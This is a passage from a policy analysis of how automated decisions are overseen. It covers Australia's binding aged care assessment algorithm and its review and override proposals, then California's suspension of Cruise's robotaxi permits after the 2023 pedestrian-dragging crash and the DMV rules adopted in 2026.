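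The minister may be able to loosen this constraint without Parliament. The Act requires the rules to prescribe funding levels ("must") but only permits them to set criteria for those levels ("may"), which seems to leave room for a rule that allows clinical judgement.

Assessors still control the answers, and at least one has used that control to get around the result. In February, HelloCare (2026) quoted a Facebook group post in which an assessor and delegate described manipulating the inputs. One post does not show how common this is. But an assessor who exaggerates a client's difficulty with walking to get a fairer level has in effect overridden the algorithm in a way that nobody can see or review. The false answer also enters the data the department uses to monitor the algorithm. An official override with a written reason would leave a better record.

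The algorithm faced fewer checks than the assessors did. According to The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had introduced it without a meaningful risk assessment. The department had also not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One called for a clear route to review, plain-language explanations and public access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other called for a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

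### What a review can correct

If an assessment contains a mistake, an assessment delegate can request a correction within 42 days of the decision. The System Governor must change a level if satisfied that the assessment was inaccurate or the decision was incorrect for any other reason. The change applies from the date of the original decision.

A person who disagrees with the level has 28 days to ask for a reconsideration. A reviewer who had no part in the decision then has 90 days to confirm, vary or replace it, and must give reasons. If the person hears nothing in that time, the law treats the original level as confirmed. Someone who uses the full 28 days may wait almost four months, receive no answer and then have to apply to the Administrative Review Tribunal. The department must arrange a new assessment first if the dispute is over residential care, but the Act doesn't require this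 for home support.

A reviewer can correct a wrong answer about the person with the brain tumour, for instance if the assessor recorded that the person could climb stairs unaided when they could not. If all the answers were right, the reviewer seems bound by the same criteria as the algorithm, so Level 3 would be the legally correct decision even if every clinician involved thought it too low.

Aged Care Guide reports the outcomes of 541 requests for review:

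| Outcome | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Decision confirmed | 92 | 17% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 24% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 40% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 19% |

Reviewers confirmed or changed 224 decisions, and changed 132 of them (59%). As with the disability insurance appeals, this is not an overall error rate, nor does it show that most of the other levels were right. Many applicants are ill, and some may not know that they can object. A withdrawal could mean that the person gave up or that the department solved the problem another way.

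Requests for review rose almost sixfold in a year, according to the Nationals. Some of that increase may reflect publicity or the larger number of assessments, but its size suggests that people do not readily accept the system.

### Consistency and clinical judgement

The department defends the binding result mainly on grounds of fairness, arguing that two people with the same needs should get the same amount, whichever assessor visits them. Money for aged care is limited, so if assessors could raise levels freely, people with a sympathetic assessor might gain at the expense of others still waiting. This argument is serious because people who override an algorithm do not always improve on it, as the research on American bail decisions found.

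Ministers also argue that the system is faster. Rae told the ABC in October 2026 that the median wait for an assessment had fallen to under a month, from as long as 10 months under the old system. That comparison probably overstates the improvement. The ANAO puts the average wait in October 2025, just before the launch, at 53.5 days, excluding assessments in hospital. More importantly, assessments can be faster without their results being binding, because most would take no longer if assessors could override the few results that looked wrong.

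Mark Butler, the health minister, said in Aged Care Insite that the aged care Royal Commission had clearly recommended the new assessment system. Taylor Fry summarises the recommendation as replacing two assessment programmes with a single process. A single process could still let a qualified person make the final decision.

Critics question whether the algorithm measures need well enough for its results to be final. According to an article in Aged Care Insite, each of the 11 tests has its own errors, which compound when the tool combines them, though independent errors can partly cancel out. The article's stronger objection is that no studies show how well the assessments predict the services people go on to use or what happens to them. The tool's consistency is worth much less if it systematically underestimates one group's needs.

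The tool may underestimate the needs of people with motor neurone disease, because the disease can progress quickly and needs may outgrow an assessment within months. Senator Paul Scarr raised the case of one person with the disease in *Senate Speech*. MND Australia called for an inquiry into the algorithm itself, as well as the complaints about it, in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (April 2026). An override would help individuals, but if the tool underestimates the needs of most people with the disease, changing the formula would be fairer than relying on each assessor to notice.

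### One decision, the tool or its authority

By mid-2026, there were several competing proposals to change this arrangement. The Weekly Source (2026) reported that Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, had introduced a bill under which the IAT would serve "in a supporting capacity only". Assessors could record a different outcome based on their professional judgement. This comes closest to revocation, because assessors would keep using the tool but its result would no longer bind them. The reported changes concern the assessment, so Parliament or the minister might also have had to amend the criteria that turn an assessment into a level.

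The Senate passed the bill at the start of July, with only the governing Labor Party voting against it. In the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority, the government moved to shut down debate, according to Aged Care Insite. The bill had not become law by early December.

The Ombudsman's report recommended a narrower change, legislation that would let assessment delegates substitute a decision when the algorithm's result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The algorithm would keep its authority to decide, subject to this override. The second ground could be very broad, since more funding is in almost anyone's interests, so delegates would need guidance on when to refuse an override.

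In late November a Senate committee urged faster action than the Ombudsman had. In its interim report, the committee called for immediate changes to the law so that assessors could override the algorithm, according to Yesil (2026) in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*. The committee found that flawed scoring caused severe delays in care and raised costs. Yesil adds that older people were ending up in hospital before they received support. This is compatible with Rae's figures on waiting times, because a person can be assessed quickly and then wait for adequate care.

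The government accepted six of the Ombudsman's ten recommendations, but not the override. Rae said the department had accepted the others "at least in principle". Parliament had already legislated for the government's alternative, an escalation route due to start on 11 January 2027. An assessor will be able to advise that the tool is unsuitable for someone with complex conditions. If a delegate in the department agrees, the person's level can be set by what Rae called "an alternate clinically informed approach".

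Rae acknowledged that escalation and override are "importantly different". An override depends on whether the result is wrong for this person, while escalation depends on whether the tool can properly assess this kind of person at all. An 84-year-old with ordinary frailty and an implausibly low level might not qualify for escalation, because the tool was designed for people like her. The person with the brain tumour might qualify, but only if both the assessor and the department agreed.

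The escalation route also depends on the department's capacity. Rae expected about half a million assessments in 2026. If assessors escalated 1% of them, the department would receive 5,000 cases that year, or about 20 every working day.

These measures act on different things:

| Measure | What would change | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correction or review | One person's level, within the existing criteria | Available |
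| Escalation | One person's level, by another method | Due on 11 January 2027 |
| The Ombudsman's override | One person's level, whenever a delegate finds good reason | Not adopted |
| New rules or equations | Levels in all later assessments | An independent review is due to report in the first half of 2027 |
| Ruston's bill | The tool's authority to bind assessors | Passed by the Senate, stalled in the House |

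None of the proposals would automatically reopen old cases. If the independent review finds that the equations give too little weight to a condition, people the algorithm has already assessed may keep their levels until they ask for a reassessment or the government arranges one.

### What an accuracy test would miss

The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct. If a test found that the algorithm agreed with a panel of experienced clinicians in 95% of cases, then with half a million assessments a year, 25,000 people would still be left with a level that the panel would have changed. Under the present rules, assessors have no power to help those people, and a test of the algorithm's accuracy would not reveal this.

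A test that used the recorded answers could also miss cases where assessors had adjusted them. The algorithm might appear to choose the right level for a person only because an assessor had overstated that person's needs. To find these cases, researchers would have to reassess people and compare the new answers with the old ones.

The department told assessment organisations that "clear legal guidance" supported the limits on overrides, but it blacked out the legal advice and much of the internal discussion in the file it released. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the lawyers thought the rules left no room for judgement, or whether anyone proposed changing the rules before the launch. The file also does not identify who first decided that assessors should lose the power to override.

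The Ombudsman did not establish how often people receive the wrong level. Review outcomes do not help much, because a changed decision could reflect a mistaken answer, a misapplied rule or new evidence about the person's health. To separate these causes, the department would have to publish the reason for each change. It would also have to count the cases in which a reviewer thought the level was too low but had no power to raise it.

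## Cruise's robotaxi permits traced through all four stages

The Australian government runs the aged care algorithm it authorised, whereas California authorised a private company, Cruise, to run driverless taxis and relied on the company for information about what the cars had done. General Motors (GM) owned about 79% of Cruise. The state suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023, three weeks after one of Cruise's cars dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street.

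### Permits, evidence and operating conditions

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them to serve the public. Cruise held all three. To charge for driverless rides, it also needed permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger carriers. Cruise was the cars' principal because they drove on its behalf, and the state's permits made that driving lawful.

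For a deployment permit, a company had to describe its testing, including the miles driven and any collisions that caused injury. It also had to certify that its cars could obey traffic law, that they stored sensor data from at least 30 seconds before any collision, and that it had concluded from its own tests that they were safe. The DMV decided whether the evidence the company produced was good enough. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* shows these older requirements together with the changes made in 2026.

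A permit's scope depends on the rules' "operational design domain", the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a company says its cars can drive themselves. The company must certify that the cars cannot do so outside those conditions. Cruise's first deployment permit, in 2021, covered parts of San Francisco from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., at up to 30 mph, and allowed driving in light rain and light fog. The CPUC approved paid rides under similar limits in June 2022.

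In August 2023 the CPUC let Cruise offer paid rides at any hour. San Francisco did not issue permits itself, but it had asked the CPUC to make the cars meet safety requirements first, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). Within days of the approval, Cruise cars blocked emergency crews, froze at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only powers over a permit were to suspend or revoke it, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet, according to a briefing for legislators, the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

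### Nine seconds on Fifth Street

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to reconstruct the crash of 2 October 2023 and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the CPUC. Stanford CIS (2024) criticised the heavy redactions in Exponent's analysis and noted that the firm is known for working with defendants. The redactions hide much of how the software makes decisions, but the published version gives the timing in detail.

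At about 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side at a green light. A woman was crossing ahead of them against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph without braking |
| 0.78 before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane; the car would have to brake by now to avoid her |
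| 0.25 before | The car begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 after | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 after | It stops |
| 1.83 after | It moves off again to pull over |
| 5.8 after | It detects a mismatch in its wheel rotation and begins an immediate stop |
| 8.8 after | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. The software had predicted her path and the Nissan's, but did not account for the possibility that a collision between them might throw her into the robotaxi's lane. Exponent also concluded that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and, unlike the robotaxi, would not have made the second movement without checking.

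The car moved off because of two errors. Just before the impact, the sensors its collision system relied on detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the system wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but after a side impact it tried to pull over into the outermost lane. Although it was already in that lane, a mislabelled edge on its map led it to reject the spot and look for another. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them as a person's.

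Remote staff in Arizona could see some of this. According to Cruise's interview notes, one remembered being able to "see and hear the bumps", and another saw the car already pulling over. Cruise told the DMV that remote staff were connected when the car moved, but that it moved without their input and they gave input only after it stopped. The car's first stop lasted less than a tenth of a second, so nobody could have vetoed the manoeuvre in time. Someone with a stop button might have cut the manoeuvre short during the next seven seconds, although Exponent estimates that drivers need two or three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night.

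### The limits in force

The operating conditions did not help, because they govern where and when a car may drive. This car was in its service area and stayed below the 25 mph speed limit. Halving the fleet had reduced the number of cars that might meet such a situation but had not changed how they would respond.

The state's rules also ask companies to explain how a car will stop safely after a system failure, including how it will leave the traffic lanes where practicable. San Francisco had complained of driverless cars blocking lanes for anywhere from minutes to hours. Cruise designed its pullover manoeuvre to keep a stopped car out of traffic. That makes sense after a minor scrape, but it can drag and severely injure a person trapped under the car.

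The only rule in Cruise's software that could have prevented the dragging was the emergency stop after a frontal collision. But that rule relied on the same faulty tracking data that had placed the woman beside the car. No separate check kept the car still until someone had looked underneath. The wheel monitor finally stopped the car, but only because it registered her resistance to the car's movement as a mechanical problem.

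### The suspension and the recall

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (California DMV, 2023) cites four provisions, two about the danger from the cars and two about what the company had done or failed to disclose. According to the testing order (California DMV, 2023), the pullover had increased the risk to the woman, and Cruise's silence about it had hindered the department's assessment of the cars' safety.

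The suspension had no end date. Cruise could ask for a hearing, but the suspension would stay in force in the meantime, and police could impound any car that violated it. To get its permits back, Cruise had to explain the cause of the crash, show that it had tested its changes, and say why it had not shared complete data at first. It could still test its cars with safety drivers.

The order applied only in California, but Cruise voluntarily stopped driverless driving everywhere, including in Arizona and Texas. It informed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, on 27 October. On 2 November it filed a recall of the driving systems in 950 cars. Cruise had written a software update that would have kept the car stationary after the October collision, and promised to install the update before resuming driverless service.

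### The dispute over the video

Cruise had a 45-second video from nine cameras that showed the dragging. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before the company briefed regulators on 3 October. Quinn Emanuel reconstructed those briefings:

| Time | Audience | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | The connection was poor, and the presenter paused the video at the impact and never resumed it. NHTSA received a copy within hours |
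| 11:30 a.m. | DMV and highway patrol | The DMV says the footage ended at the first stop. Most Cruise participants said they played the full video, with interruptions |
| About 12:30 p.m. | CPUC, by phone | A Cruise employee says he offered the video. The CPUC analyst says he did not |
| 3:30 p.m. | City transport, police and fire officials | The video played properly. An official asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath, and Cruise said yes |

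Cruise did not mention the dragging in the first three conversations. Its staff planned to show the video without explaining it and to answer questions. A forensic check of the presenter's computer could not determine which version of the video the DMV had seen. Quinn Emanuel considered this dispute irrelevant, because Cruise should have told the DMV about the dragging in any case. That seems right, since a regulator can't ask about something it doesn't know happened.

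The city officials who had a clear view of the dragging had no power over the permits. The DMV says it learned of the movement from another government agency, which it does not name. On 10 October it asked Cruise for the video. Three days later Cruise showed the DMV a different compilation, without the camera angles that best showed the impact and the pullover. The DMV objected, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second version that day.

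The DMV's decision depended on this recording because the car held the best evidence of what it had done. Police could have impounded the car on the night of the crash, but they let Cruise take it away in exchange for a 14-second clip that ended before the dragging. The DMV then waited ten days for the full video and took another 11 to suspend the permits. Other Cruise cars kept driving with the same fault throughout the delay, and Cruise's silence explains only about half of it.

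Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone at Cruise had meant to mislead regulators. It interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators, and its clients were Cruise and GM. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation. The admission concerned a written report rather than the video meetings, but it makes Quinn Emanuel's finding harder to accept.

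### Penalties and GM's exit

Cruise paid $500,000 under its agreement with the prosecutors. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million for crash reports that left out the dragging. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise had offered $75,000 to settle the CPUC's allegations of a cover-up, which could have cost it $1.5 million. Cruise ultimately paid $112,500 in that case.

These sums totalled about $2.1 million, tiny beside the more than $10 billion that GM had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. The chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise never regained permission to drive without a human in California. In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time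 and money needed to expand. The suspension probably weakened the business, but GM might have given up on robotaxis anyway.

### California's rules since April 2026

On 28 April 2026 the DMV adopted rules that give it options short of suspension. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather. The DMV can also shorten a company's operating hours or require the company to put a person back in the car.

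| Measure | When the state can use it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of noncompliance | A police officer sees an apparent traffic violation | The DMV learns of it; no fixed penalty |
| Request for information | The DMV wants details of an incident | Failure to answer is a ground for suspension |
| Restriction | A problem does not call for full suspension | The company keeps operating within narrower limits |
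| Suspension or revocation after 30 days' notice | Grounds include misleading submissions and unreasonable risk | The affected cars must stop |
| Immediate suspension or revocation | Grounds include an imminent hazard and misrepresented safety information | The affected cars must stop at once |

The DMV could now order the kind of fleet cut it had to negotiate with Cruise in 2023. A company can have a restriction lifted by submitting data that shows how it has dealt with the problem.

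Police have been able to issue notices of noncompliance since 1 July. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car, and the company has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it urgent. The California State Assembly points out that police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so a company might hide a violation by withholding the notice. The DMV says repeated or severe violations may lead to stronger measures, including revocation, as reported in KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*.

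The new rules only partly reduce the DMV's dependence on companies for evidence. Companies with deployment permits must now send the DMV their federal crash reports, but Cruise left the dragging out of its federal reports, so copies would not have revealed it. The required recorder still only has to cover the 30 seconds before a collision, and the dragging happened afterwards. The DMV can demand other video if the company has kept it.

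Under the California DMV's rules, new applicants for ordinary cars must drive 50,000 test miles at each stage and submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the cars are safe. Companies also need approval before they add new areas, road types, hours or car models, raise the top speed by more than 15 mph, or drop a restriction such as one on fog. The list does not include changes to how the software responds to a collision, so a company could change when its cars pull over after hitting someone without needing approval.

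### Pony.ai and Waymo

By June 2026 the DMV had acted against only one other operator, Pony.ai, according to the California State Assembly. In October 2021 one of its test cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign less than 2.5 seconds after a rounding error shut down its driving system. The DMV quickly withdrew Pony.ai's driverless permit, whereas Cruise kept its own for three weeks after a serious injury, partly because the DMV did not know what had happened. Pony.ai corrected the code, and NHTSA accepted the fix for the three cars affected. By late 2022 the DMV had let the company resume testing, but only with a safety driver.

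A more recent case involved Waymo, which carries over a million passengers a month in California. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, its cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one waited 53 minutes on hold. The mayor finally phoned Waymo's chief executive. Waymo later updated its software, and the DMV did not suspend its permit.

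The city could see that cars were blocking its streets without Waymo's records. The DMV lacked a proportionate response, since a suspension would have stranded many passengers over a problem that arose in a blackout. Under the 2026 rules, the DMV could limit the number of cars in the affected area or require staff in them. Companies must now also answer emergency calls within 30 seconds.

### Permits compared with software grants

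A regulator can suspend a permit over conduct that nobody foresaw. The DMV could suspend any company whose cars were unsafe, so it did not need a specific rule against dragging pedestrians. The shop's payment service, by contrast, enforces only the limits that someone has entered. The DMV could also take Cruise's silence into account. It had to state its reasons and what Cruise must do to return, whereas the holder of a cancelled token gets no such explanation.

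But a permit cannot block an individual action. The payment service stops an excessive refund before any money moves, whereas the DMV acted 22 days after the crash. Its order also relied on Cruise to take the cars off the road, under threat of impoundment.

California now combines the two in emergencies. A fire chief, for instance, can send a company an electronic message that closes an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. If a car enters the closed area, the DMV may restrict or suspend the company's permit. The fire chief still depends on the company's software to pass the order on, so the city would have to test the connection before an emergency.
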